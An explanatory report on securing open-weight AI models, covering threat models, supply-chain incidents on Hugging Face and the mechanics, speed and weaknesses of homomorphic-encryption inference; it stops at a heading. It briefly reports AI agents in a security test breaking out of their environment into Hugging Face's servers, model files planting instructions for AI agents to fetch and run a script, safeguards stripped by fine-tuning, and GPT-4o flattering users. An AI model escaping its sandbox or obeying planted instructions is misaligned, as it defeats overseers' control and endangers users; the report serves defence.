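# Security tools for open-weight AI models: encrypted computation, supply-chain protection, monitoring, and their limits

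## What are these tools meant to protect, and from whom?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's answers. Meta's Llama series, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. A closed-weight model stays on the servers of the company that built it, and customers use it through an online service.

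A company that keeps its model's weights to itself can filter requests, close the accounts of people who misuse the model and withdraw a faulty version. When an open-weight model is downloaded, whoever runs it is responsible for securing it. In joint guidance of October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned business customers that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

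Many tools now exist to fill that gap. Some let a machine compute on encrypted prompts, others sign or scan model files, and others monitor a running model or help to recognise a copy of it. These tools were designed against different attackers, and people can easily assume that a tool stops attackers it wasn't designed for. This section therefore starts with who the parties are and what each can do to the others.

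### What a release contains

A model release is a set of files, the largest of which hold the weights. A configuration file records the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers, so that software can assemble it. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered fragments that the model processes. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into a single text for the model and labels who said what. Some releases also include loader code, which are scripts that install what the model needs and start it. GGUF, the usual format for running models on one's own computer, packs most of this into one file. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that every GGUF file carries a chat template, which the running software applies to each prompt.

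The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, along with software for running it, a 47-page technical report and a licence that imposes obligations on large commercial users, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, object that most developers do not disclose their training data, so a buyer can inspect every number in a model and still not know what data it was trained on.

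The mixture of file types matters for security because templates and loader scripts are programs. An attacker who changes one can do harm without altering the weights.

### Five roles, and why people run models themselves

The developer trains the model, and the hub distributes its files. The deployer runs the model, often inside a product, on machines that the host owns. The user sends prompts to the model.

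Notion, a workspace application, shows how these parties fit together. A developer trains an open-weight model and uploads it to a hub. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, where any member can publish and most models can be downloaded without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Notion, the deployer, builds such a model into its product. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that until November 2026 it paid a host, the AI infrastructure company Fireworks, to serve open-weight models for it. The user is a Notion customer who types a question and has probably never heard of Fireworks.

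One party may fill several roles, as when a hobbyist running a model on a laptop is deployer, host and user at once. There may also be more parties than roles. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks kept some of its research machines with an outside cloud provider, and that intruders reached the company that way in October 2026. Development can also continue beyond the original developer, because anyone with the files can fine-tune the model (continue its training on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour) and upload the result for others to download.

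*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a component from practical access to it. Model weights are of little use without the computing infrastructure needed to serve them, and hosts exist because many deployers rent that infrastructure.

*The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as reasons to use open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year. According to the same article, Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs then fell by 90%.

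An incident in July 2026 illustrates the case for control. AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safety restrictions blocked the work, co-founder Thomas Wolf said in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company switched to an open model that it could adapt and run in its own environment. An open letter on Microsoft's site argues that open weights also benefit the public, because many outside teams can examine them and fix the problems they find. Microsoft and the other signatories have a commercial interest in this argument, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no such interest, also credits open weights with more transparency and wider testing.

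The privacy argument for open-weight models is weaker than it seems for anyone who rents machines, because their prompts go to a host instead of a closed-model company.

### Six attackers

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what the defender wants to protect. A tool is secure only relative to a particular threat model.

Two cryptographic tools, hashes and key pairs, come up repeatedly. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. Hugging Face had disabled a harmful model, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a file with an identical hash still available from Ollama, another distributor, and could identify it without downloading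 it. Public and private keys are a linked pair of numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can open, or to check a signature that only the private key could have made.

The table sets out six threat models and the tools that address each.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | Who bears the harm | Tools aimed at it |
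|---|---|---|---|
| Curious host | Reads prompts and answers on its own machines | User, deployer | Homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it; trusted execution environments, hardware areas whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read |
| Thief | Copies weights that their owner has kept private | Developer, or a deployer with its own fine-tuned version | Encrypted weights; weights locked to particular hardware |
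| Impostor | Publishes a fake under a trusted-looking name | Deployer | Model signatures, which prove that a named party vouched for exactly these files |
| Tamperer | Alters a genuine model and passes it on | Deployer, user | Hashes and signatures; file scanning; tests for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present |
| Abusive user | Asks a hosted model for harmful help | Third parties, deployer | Guard models, separate classifiers that check inputs or outputs; monitoring; account checks |
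| Abusive deployer | Runs a private copy for harmful ends | Third parties | Filtered training data; training that resists later tampering; methods for tracing copies |

The Fireworks break-ins bear on two of these. Notion told its customers in November 2026 that the intruders might have obtained stored chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Notion had sent the transcripts to Fireworks for a feature that analyses how customers use AI. Fireworks said it had no evidence that live prompts or outputs had leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews. Nobody has accused Fireworks of snooping, but text that a host can read is also within reach of anyone who breaks into the host, so the threat of a curious host matters even to deployers who trust theirs.

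TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that the intruders also took what Fireworks called "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. Theft is a concern even when a model's original weights are public, because a company that fine-tunes the model on its own records then has new weights it never meant to publish.

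Impersonating a trusted model takes very little technical skill. In May 2026 a page on Hugging Face copied, almost word for word, the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine open-weight model for removing personal details from text. The fake page's loader script fetched a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but HiddenLayer, the security company that identified the fake, thought the count was "almost certainly artificially inflated", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports. The count is therefore poor evidence of how many people were fooled. Inflating it would have helped the deception, since people read popularity as a sign of safety.

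There has been at least one large count of tampering. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. According to KIberblick's summary, two hid a Windows trojan in the model file, and three carried instructions meant to make AI agents fetch and run a script. Five is a small number, but it includes only what the scan could recognise. An intruder inside the hub could reach far more people by altering files they already trust. After the July attack, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

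The deployer of a hosted model can monitor abusive users and cut them off. But some criminals pose as legitimate users, stealing access credentials and running models at the victim's expense. Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, according to Greig.

Nobody monitors how an abusive deployer uses a model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone has removed their safeguards. A tag does not show misuse, and Hugging Face's own trouble with refusals that month suggests one legitimate reason to want such a model. The evidence of harm is firmer for image models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites findings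 that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Protecting the deployer, or restraining the deployer

In the last row of the table, the tool is meant to stop the same person who would have to keep it switched on. In every other row, someone in charge of the model or its files wants the tool to work. A company that checks a signature, encrypts its prompts or filters its users' requests is protecting itself or its customers, so it has no reason to sabotage the tool. These tools can still fail, sometimes badly, when an attacker defeats them or the deployer never installs them.

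On a hosted service, a guard model sits between the user and the main model, on machines the user cannot touch. If the same guard model is included in a download, the new owner can leave it out. Casper and colleagues call such filters valuable to release but "trivial" to disable, so they exclude them from the safeguards they think have distinct implications for open weights. This is reasonable if the worry is a malicious deployer, but the filters are still useful to deployers who want their chatbots to behave well, as most of the companies in the surveys above presumably do.

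A developer who wants to restrain an unwilling deployer has two broad options. The developer can try to build the restraint into the weights, where it is harder to remove, or can withhold usable weights by encrypting them or tying them to special hardware. The second option gives up much of what made the model open. Casper and colleagues treat encrypted and hardware-locked deployments as possible steps toward a release, but do not count them as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently.

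They also list six features that make the risks of open weights hard to manage:

- Users can disable any safety tool that is external to the model.
- They can tamper with the model itself, by fine-tuning or other changes, to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. With enough data, fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only hope to make the work onerous.
- Weights spread quickly and irreversibly.
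- No central party can monitor how people use them or enforce rules of use.
- Supply chains are longer, often with several rounds of modification in different countries. A single participant can slip in a backdoor, and it becomes difficult to say who is accountable.
- Researchers struggle to find out how far a model has spread and what people do with it.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, as two OpenAI models illustrate. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

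Some of these difficulties look easier to fix than others. Hubs are well placed to keep better records, which could clear up some of the confusion about supply chains and where copies go. But better records won't give a developer control over a file on someone else's disk.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts responses into three groups. Model-based strategies apply to the model itself and include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, fine-tuning the model to resist tampering, and using marks or tests to identify its origin. Scaffolding-based strategies are external safeguards that accompany the model, such as content filters and watermarks on its output. Procedural strategies are decisions about release: audits with full access to the weights, staged release, customer checks, withdrawing a model,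 or not publishing the weights at all.

Scaffolding is the group of tools that a hostile deployer can discard at once. The Institute still lists it because it prevents accidents, hinders unsophisticated abusers and gives honest companies something to build into their products. Its researchers' best guess is that training-data filtering and full-access audits are among the most important techniques. Both take effect while the developer can still decide whether to release the weights.

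The Institute is concerned with harm that people do with a model. Its post does not discuss encrypted prompts or signed files, and a deployer worried about a prying host or a counterfeit download needs cryptography and secure hardware instead.

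## How can a model compute on a prompt it cannot read?

In homomorphic encryption, a client encrypts its data with a key it keeps secret and sends the resulting ciphertext to a server. The server adds and multiplies ciphertexts without decrypting them, then sends back an encrypted result. The client decrypts this result and gets the answer that the same arithmetic would have given on the unencrypted data. Language models mostly add and multiply, so a host can in principle run one on a prompt it can't read.

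*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (Guo, Nabokov and colleagues) traces the problem of computing on encrypted data to the 1970s and credits the cryptographer Craig Gentry with the first solution, in 2009. His scheme was a form of fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), where "fully" means that the computation can go on for any length of time.

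### A toy example

A scheme small enough to work by hand shows the mechanism. It is not secure, and nobody should use it for anything.

The client's secret is the number 7. To encrypt a message m, the client picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes b = 7a + 100m + e. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). The factor of 100, called the scale, keeps the small error from being confused with the message.

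To encrypt 3, suppose the client picks a = 12 and an error of 1. Then b = 84 + 300 + 1 = 385. To encrypt 5, it picks a = 20 and an error of −2, so b = 140 + 500 − 2 = 638.

The server has a very small model with two public weights, 4 and 1, and must compute 4 × 3 + 1 × 5. It multiplies both halves of the first ciphertext by 4, then adds the corresponding halves of the second ciphertext.

| | Message | Ciphertext | Error inside |
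|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | (12, 385) | 1 |
| Second input | 5 | (20, 638) | −2 |
| 4 × first + 1 × second | 17 | (68, 2178) | 2 |

The client takes the last pair and subtracts 7 × 68 = 476 from 2178. That leaves 1702, which is 17 scaled by 100, plus an error of 2 that rounding removes.

The server's arithmetic also acted on the errors: 4 × 1 + (−2) = 2. Larger weights make larger errors. With a weight of 60 instead of 4, the right answer would be 185, but the client would decrypt 18,558 and round it to 186. For rounding to be safe, the scale must be more than twice the size of the error, according to *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021). A long computation therefore needs either an enormous scale or a way to reduce the error.

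The errors are inconvenient, but the security depends on them. Without them, anyone who knew one message and its ciphertext could find the secret by subtraction and division. The errors hardly help in the toy example because the numbers are small. An attacker who tries every secret from 1 to 30 will find that only 7 leaves both input ciphertexts close to a multiple of 100.

Real schemes replace a and the secret with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. All the arithmetic wraps round at a huge number called the modulus, the way hours wrap round at twelve. Recovering a secret from noisy equations of this kind is called the Learning With Errors problem, and cryptographers know of no efficient way to solve it at the sizes real systems use. These schemes also have a public key for encrypting.

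### Packing many numbers into one ciphertext

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after the initials of its designers, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. CKKS leaves out the final rounding, so a client that expects 17 might get 17.02. Neural networks already work with approximate numbers, so a little more error usually does no harm. Li and Micciancio explain that because CKKS does not need the large scale that exact rounding requires, errors grow much more slowly and the server can compute for longer before it has to deal with them.

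CKKS also packs a whole vector into one ciphertext. If the polynomials have N coefficients, the ciphertext has N/2 slots, each holding one number. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, a September 2026 system that runs Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts. Themis sets N to 65,536, which gives 32,768 slots. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 4,096 numbers, so a 128-token prompt fills 16 ciphertexts at one number per slot.

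A single addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once, but it only combines numbers in matching slots, such as slot 5 of one ciphertext with slot 5 of the other. Multiplying a vector by a matrix requires combining numbers from different slots, so the server also needs rotations, which shift every number by the same number of slots.

A server can multiply the encrypted vector (3, 5) by a weight matrix with rows (4, 1) and (2, 3) using only slot-by-slot multiplication, one rotation and an addition. It reads the matrix along its diagonals, which are (4, 3) and (1, 2), with the second wrapping around the edge. It multiplies the encrypted vector by the first diagonal to get (12, 15). Then it rotates the vector to (5, 3) and multiplies by the second diagonal to get (5, 6). Adding the two results gives (17, 21), which is the correct product.

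Each rotation requires an evaluation key, which the client makes in advance and sends to the server. Evaluation keys let the server transform ciphertexts but not read them. Applying these keys takes a lot of computation, and *FESC* (2026), a paper on encrypted inference for long prompts, reports that it accounts for most of the work when CKKS runs on graphics processors. Much of the engineering in this field goes into arranging numbers in slots so that each step's output is already in the order the next step requires.

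### Why multiplication runs out

The toy server multiplied only by public whole numbers. Two things get harder when it multiplies one ciphertext by another.

Multiplying two ciphertexts gives a product that contains the secret squared, and the server needs another evaluation key to turn it back into an ordinary ciphertext. Multiplication also increases the scale. At a scale of 100, the numbers 3 and 5 are stored as roughly 300 and 500. Their product is roughly 150,000, which represents 15 at a scale of 10,000. If nothing reduced the scale, it would keep growing with each multiplication until the numbers reached the modulus.

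CKKS deals with this by rescaling. After a multiplication, the server divides the ciphertext by about the original scale, which turns 150,000 back into 1,500. The division also shrinks the modulus, which starts as a product of many factors and loses one with each rescaling. The number of factors still available is the ciphertext's level, and at level zero the server can't multiply any more. Themis uses a modulus chain of depth 37.

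Multiplying by a public weight also uses up a level, as *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) explains. The toy example avoided this only because 4 and 1 are whole numbers. Real weights are mostly fractions, which need their own scale.

A 32-layer model needs far more than 37 multiplications in a row, so the server has to refresh its ciphertexts during the computation. This step, called bootstrapping, was Gentry's central idea. The client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. The server then runs the decryption formula homomorphically, with the key and the message both still encrypted. The result is a ciphertext of the same message, with levels available again for more multiplications.

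Bootstrapping is slow, and in CKKS it adds some error. Some designs avoid it, including *FESC*, which uses CKKS without bootstrapping, and earlier hybrid systems that combined homomorphic encryption with other cryptographic protocols. Fan and colleagues object that hybrid protocols generally need the client, or several servers that don't collude, to exchange large amounts of data throughout the computation. With Themis, by contrast, the client only sends its input and waits for the result.

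### One layer of an encrypted Llama

The client does the first step itself. It splits the prompt into tokens, looks up each token's 4,096 numbers in the model's embedding table, encrypts those numbers and sends them off with the evaluation keys.

Llama-3-8B then passes these numbers through 32 layers of the same design. Each layer first normalises each token's numbers by dividing them by their typical size. The server then multiplies them by three weight matrices to make a query, a key (unrelated to cryptographic keys) and a value for each token. This is the toy calculation on a much larger scale, with the weights in plaintext and only the activations, the numbers derived from the prompt, encrypted.

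The server next calculates how much each token should draw on itself and on each earlier token. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each of these tokens to get a score. Queries and keys both come from the prompt, so this step multiplies two ciphertexts. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the server multiplies the encrypted shares by the encrypted values. It then multiplies the result by another public weight matrix to complete the attention step.

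For the rest of the layer, the server processes each token separately. After a second normalisation, it uses public weight matrices to expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. It then applies a function called SiLU to part of the result, multiplies two encrypted vectors slot by slot, and uses a last matrix to bring the size back to 4,096. Finally, it bootstraps the result and starts on the next layer.

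One pass like this over a 128-token prompt takes Themis about six minutes on a single high-end graphics processor and produces only the next token. A longer answer needs a pass for every token. An ordinary model saves work by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens, and *Cachemir* does the same under encryption. The server keeps them as ciphertexts and adds new ones as the answer grows.

### Functions that arithmetic can't reach

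CKKS can add and multiply, but normalisation, SiLU and softmax also need division, square roots or exponentials, which it can't compute. The usual solution is to approximate each function with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications.

A polynomial can only imitate a function over a limited interval, and the width of the interval matters a great deal. The curve x² and its best straight-line imitation make a simple case. Between −1 and 1, the best line is never off by more than 0.5. Between −2 and 2, the best line is off by as much as 2. To get back to the old accuracy on the wider interval, one needs a polynomial of higher degree. Fan and colleagues quote a standard bound, under which a sufficient degree is

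d ≥ h · (C/τ)^(1/s)

where h is half the width of the interval, τ is the largest error allowed, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Under this bound, doubling the width doubles the degree. The bound is sufficient and not always necessary, and for very smooth functions the true degree can be a good deal lower. But a higher degree generally means more multiplications in sequence, which use up levels and may bring on more bootstrapping.

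Outliers therefore increase the computation required. Language models tend to produce a few activations that are much larger than the rest, and a single one widens the interval for every slot in the ciphertext. Themis uses two remedies from earlier work. The first puts a fixed, public prefix before the prompt, because the worst outliers come from special tokens at the very start, and the server can process a public prefix ahead of time without encryption. The second mixes the coordinates to spread a large value in one across many. The server can fold most of this mixing into the weights beforehand.

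Softmax takes the most work. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total to get that score's share. Themis uses a method that Cho and colleagues published in 2024. The server first halves the scores repeatedly until they lie in a narrow interval where a polynomial of modest degree can approximate the exponential. After computing the shares, it undoes the halvings one at a time by squaring the shares and dividing each square by the sum of the squares, which has the same effect as doubling all the scores. For example, shares of 0.25 and 0.75 have squares of 0.0625 and 0.5625, which become 0.1 and 0.9 when divided by their sum. Most layers in Themis need two rounds of halving and squaring, and the last needs five.

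Ordinary software also subtracts the largest score first, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. Finding the largest of several encrypted numbers is awkward, so Themis subtracts a fixed upper bound instead. Fan and colleagues measured this bound, along with the intervals for the other functions, by running ordinary text through the unencrypted model, and then widened the intervals by a safety factor. A prompt that pushes a value outside its interval can produce a badly wrong result, because polynomials tend to become very inaccurate outside the range they were fitted to. The typical sizes of these values agreed closely between two general collections of English text, although some positions in the model deviated. That is reassuring for ordinary prose, but it is weaker evidence for source code or for prompts written to cause trouble.

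To measure the loss of accuracy, Fan and colleagues replaced the functions with polynomials and ran the model without encryption. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. It stayed at 12.79 when they allowed much larger errors in the less sensitive functions, which cut the combined degree of the SiLU polynomials from 2,048 to 736. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only 1,016 tokens. The September paper has a placeholder instead of a perplexity figure for the encrypted model. The direct evidence that the encrypted model gives good answers comes from one test prompt, on which all three runs produced the expected next token.

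### Lookup tables as an alternative

TFHE, another homomorphic scheme, encrypts one number at a time. It looks up the values of non-polynomial functions in a table instead of approximating them with polynomials.

*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a server can look up an encrypted input in a table, using one with four entries: 6, 7, 3 and 5. The server writes the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial and uses the encrypted input to rotate the list by a hidden number of places. If the input is 2, the list rotates two places and the 3 comes to the front, where the server extracts it, still encrypted. The server knows the table but not how far it rotated. Cryptographers call this operation programmable bootstrapping because it also refreshes the ciphertext.

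Table size is the weak point because a typical table has 2,048 entries, or about 11 bits of precision, which is too coarse for a function like 1/x over a wide range. *ROSETTA* gives the example of a table with four equal intervals between 0.1 and 2.0. For an input of 0.22, the table returns 2.963, but the correct answer is 4.545. A more accurate method divides the range unevenly, with more entries where the curve is steep, and stores a sloping line for each interval instead of a single value. With two segments of four intervals each, this method returns 4.571 for the same input.

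CKKS and TFHE suit different parts of softmax. The exponentials involve many numbers in a narrow range, which suits CKKS because it can process thousands of numbers at once. The division involves a single total that can vary widely, which TFHE's lookup tables handle better. *ROSETTA* therefore switches between the schemes within one softmax, and because each switch takes time, it works out in advance which operations are worth moving. *ROSETTA* reports that perplexity rose by 1.4% on average over the unencrypted model, compared with 116% for an older hybrid that used a single coarse table for every such function.

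### What the encryption guarantees

Fan and colleagues define the attacker in Themis as an honest-but-curious server, which runs the right program on the right data but studies everything it receives for clues about the prompt. The prompt and everything computed from it stay hidden from this server, provided that the version of Learning With Errors behind CKKS is as hard to solve as cryptographers believe. An intruder who broke into the server, as happened at Fireworks, would find the prompts only in encrypted form.

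The length of the prompt, the running time and the model remain visible to the server, which stores the model's weights in plaintext.

The guarantee also depends on who holds the key. If a user's own device encrypts the prompt, neither the deployer nor the host can read it. If a deployer such as Notion encrypts prompts on its own servers before passing them to a host, the host cannot read them, but the deployer still can.

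Encryption hides data but does not prove that a computation was correct, so Themis offers no protection against a server that cheats. A host could save money by running a smaller model, or return nonsense, and the client would have no built-in way to tell, since any ciphertext looks like random numbers until the client decrypts it. A cheating server might also try to recover the prompt. Li and Micciancio point out that no homomorphic scheme can be secure against an attacker who makes up ciphertexts and sees how they decrypt. A client that visibly reacts to the decrypted results could give such an attacker some of this information.

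Fan and colleagues also exclude denial of service and side channels, which are physical or behavioural clues such as patterns of memory use. These exclusions are common in the field. A company considering such a service should still take "the host cannot see your prompt" to apply only to a host that follows the rules.

### Hiding the weights from the client

*HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on blocking harmful requests under encryption, notes that some frameworks also treat the client as honest-but-curious and try to protect the server's proprietary model from it. *ROSETTA* and *Cachemir* both do this.

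Hiding the weights from the client is pointless when the model is open-weight. *Cachemir* reports its results on Llama-3-8B, whose weights any client can download. Hiding them would matter to a deployer with a private fine-tuned version, but encryption alone doesn't guarantee it. The ciphertext that the client gets back may contain information about the computation that produced it. Removing that information requires circuit privacy, an additional property that the basic security definitions don't include.

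Themis instead treats the weights as public, which simplifies the system. The client can hold the embedding table and do the lookup locally, and anyone can check how the server's copy of the weights was prepared. A client with enough hardware could run the whole model locally and would not need a server. Encrypted inference is for people who lack that hardware and don't want to trust whoever has it.

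### When a decrypted result gives away the key

CKKS passes the standard security test for encryption, which requires that an attacker who picks two messages and sees an encryption of one can't tell which it is. In 2021 Li and Micciancio showed that a scheme can pass this test and still let a passive observer recover its secret key.

The flaw is that the result is never rounded, so it still contains the error that was supposed to protect the secret. In the toy example, suppose the client tells a colleague that the result was 17.02, or 1702 before dividing by the scale. Anyone who has this figure and the ciphertext (68, 2178) can compute the secret as (2178 − 1702) / 68 = 7.

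Rounding to 17 wouldn't protect the toy example, since (2178 − 1700) / 68 is 7.03 and the attacker can guess that the exact value is 7. Rounding works in a real scheme because the numbers wrap around at the modulus, so even a tiny unknown error makes the result of the division useless. A scheme that rounds properly reveals nothing new, because an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation could already work out the exact result.

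Li and Micciancio tried the attack on the main open-source libraries. They had each library compute common statistics and functions, such as the variance of 32,768 encrypted numbers, and ran every setting 100 times. For most settings they recovered the key in all 100 runs, each within a minute, most of which was spent on encryption and computation. By the usual estimates, these settings were far more secure than applications normally require. The few failures came with extreme settings in which the libraries' arithmetic had introduced rounding errors. The libraries implemented CKKS correctly, but the definition of security behind it was too weak.

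The attack works only if an attacker obtains a decrypted result. Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020), in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, responded to an early version of the work by examining which applications the attack affects. *Making CKKS More Secure*, by developers of the OpenFHE library, identifies the affected cases as those in which results are published or shared with someone who isn't completely trusted. A common concern is hospitals that pool encrypted records under one key. A researcher who receives a single statistic, and can also see the ciphertexts, might recover the key and read every patient's file.

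A private chat is safer because the client keeps the decrypted scores to itself. Even if the client posts the answer online, it posts only words, and picking a word from a list of scores discards the fine digits that the attack relies on. An application would create a risk if it shared the scores themselves, perhaps by logging them with an outside analytics company or sending them back to the host for debugging. The host already has the ciphertexts, so if it also had the scores, it might recover the key and could then read every prompt the client had encrypted with it.

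The obvious repair is for the client to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. The PALISADE library shipped a version of this before the attack became public, and Li and Micciancio confirmed that it blocked their original attack, though this did not prove that no other attack could work. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, by Li, Micciancio and colleagues, supplied a proof in 2022. At the usual security level, the noise has to be about 75 bits in size, or about 45 under a more relaxed definition of security that they argue is adequate. Each additional bit doubles the noise, so the client must either accept a less accurate result or start with larger and slower ciphertexts.

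Li and colleagues showed that the noise has to match the largest error the computation could have produced, and that estimating the actual error in a particular ciphertext isn't enough. OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE, had adopted the proven formula but fed it an estimate of the average error. An attacker who chooses unusual inputs can make the real error much larger than average, and in 2024 Guo and colleagues used this to recover the secret key from one shared result. They also defeated a variant that derives the noise from the ciphertext itself, so that repeated requests can't average it away. They advise anyone who shares decrypted results to plan for the worst-case error and accept the loss of precision, and note that Microsoft's SEAL library doesn't allow the sharing of decrypted results at all.

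## How slow is encrypted inference, and is secure hardware a faster substitute?

Most papers on encrypted inference measure how long the model takes either to process the prompt or to generate each later token, but not both, so their headline figures are hard to compare.

### Processing the prompt

Fan and colleagues timed the first pass with Themis on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), using a 128-token prompt (about 100 English words). All 32 layers of Llama-3-8B took 366.4 seconds and needed 58.9 GiB of the card's 80 GB of memory. The time excludes the client's own work, such as encrypting the prompt.

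An earlier design, THOR, took 1,651.9 seconds on the same card with the same prompt, which makes Themis 4.5 times faster. However, THOR's designers built it for BERT-base, a much smaller model, and Fan and colleagues adapted it to Llama. THOR's designers might have produced a faster Llama version.

Most of the gain came from data handling. Before a server can multiply a ciphertext by a weight, it has to encode the weight as a polynomial. The adapted THOR needed 425,984 of these polynomials for each layer. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, and encoding them on demand repeats the same work. In one layer, the adapted THOR took 41.37 seconds to multiply by the weight matrices, including 30.33 seconds preparing weights. Themis arranges the prompt's numbers so that several ciphertexts can use the same encoded weight, which cut the total to 5.32 seconds and the preparation to 1.07 seconds.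 Themis therefore has much less of this overhead left to remove.

A single pass could be enough for a question with a one-word answer, such as whether a patient's notes mention an allergy. But a 200-token answer (about 150 words) would take around 20 hours if the server repeated the full pass for every token, not counting the extra time needed as the text grows.

Encrypting only the sensitive part of a prompt can save time. Fan and colleagues cite a system by Park and colleagues that processed 4,096 tokens with Llama-2-7B but encrypted only the last 128. It took 85 seconds on eight consumer graphics cards. This approach suits a private question about a long public document, if the user doesn't mind the host knowing which document it is.

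### Writing the answer

*Cachemir* stores encrypted keys and values from earlier tokens, so each new token needs much less computation. It reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on one A100, the H100's predecessor, with a 64-token prompt and 512 tokens in total. At that rate, a 200-token answer takes about 5.4 hours.

*ROSETTA*, which switches between two encryption schemes, reports timings on an A100 of 5.18 minutes per token at a context of 512 tokens and 6.79 minutes at about 8,000. A 200-token answer would take 17 to 23 hours at those rates. The paper also reports a speed-up of 1.5 to 2.1 times over Cachemir, but it measures this against a re-implementation of Cachemir that took 8.16 minutes per token at the shorter context, five times as long as the original Cachemir paper reports. The speed-up therefore can't be applied to the 5.4-hour figure.

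| System | What the figure covers | GPU | Reported time | 200-token answer, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | One pass over a 128-token prompt | H100 | 366 s | 20 hours |
| Cachemir, original paper | One new token, 512 tokens in all | A100 | 97 s | 5.4 hours |
| Cachemir, re-implemented for ROSETTA | One new token, 512-token context | A100 | 490 s | 27 hours |
| ROSETTA | One new token, 512-token context | A100 | 311 s | 17 hours |

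The two papers agree about Cachemir's speed on ordinary processors and differ only about its speed on the GPU. Cachemir reports 477.81 seconds per layer, which comes to 4.25 hours per token over 32 layers. ROSETTA also gives 4.25 hours, although it used a different Intel Xeon.

Both papers time the model's parts separately and add up the results, which can miss costs that appear only when the parts run together. For example, Cachemir's encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the card's 80 GB of memory, and the total may leave out the time spent moving them on and off the card. Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers in sequence on one card, so their 366 seconds is the most dependable of these figures, though it covers only processing the prompt.

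The reported loss of accuracy is small. In *Cachemir*, perplexity on Wikipedia text stays at 8.83 per word, and accuracy on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing goes from 71.32% to 71.57%. In *ROSETTA*'s tests on five datasets, perplexity for Llama-3-8B rose by an average of 1.6% with its own method and 1.4% with Cachemir's. For a DeepSeek model of the same size, the increases were 3.3% and 0.3%, so ROSETTA's faster method can lose some accuracy.

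ROSETTA tested accuracy by imitating the encrypted functions in an unencrypted model. That's understandable, since testing 1,000 tokens under encryption would take more than three days, but it leaves some doubt about whether errors might build up over a long encrypted answer.

### Compared with an ordinary GPU

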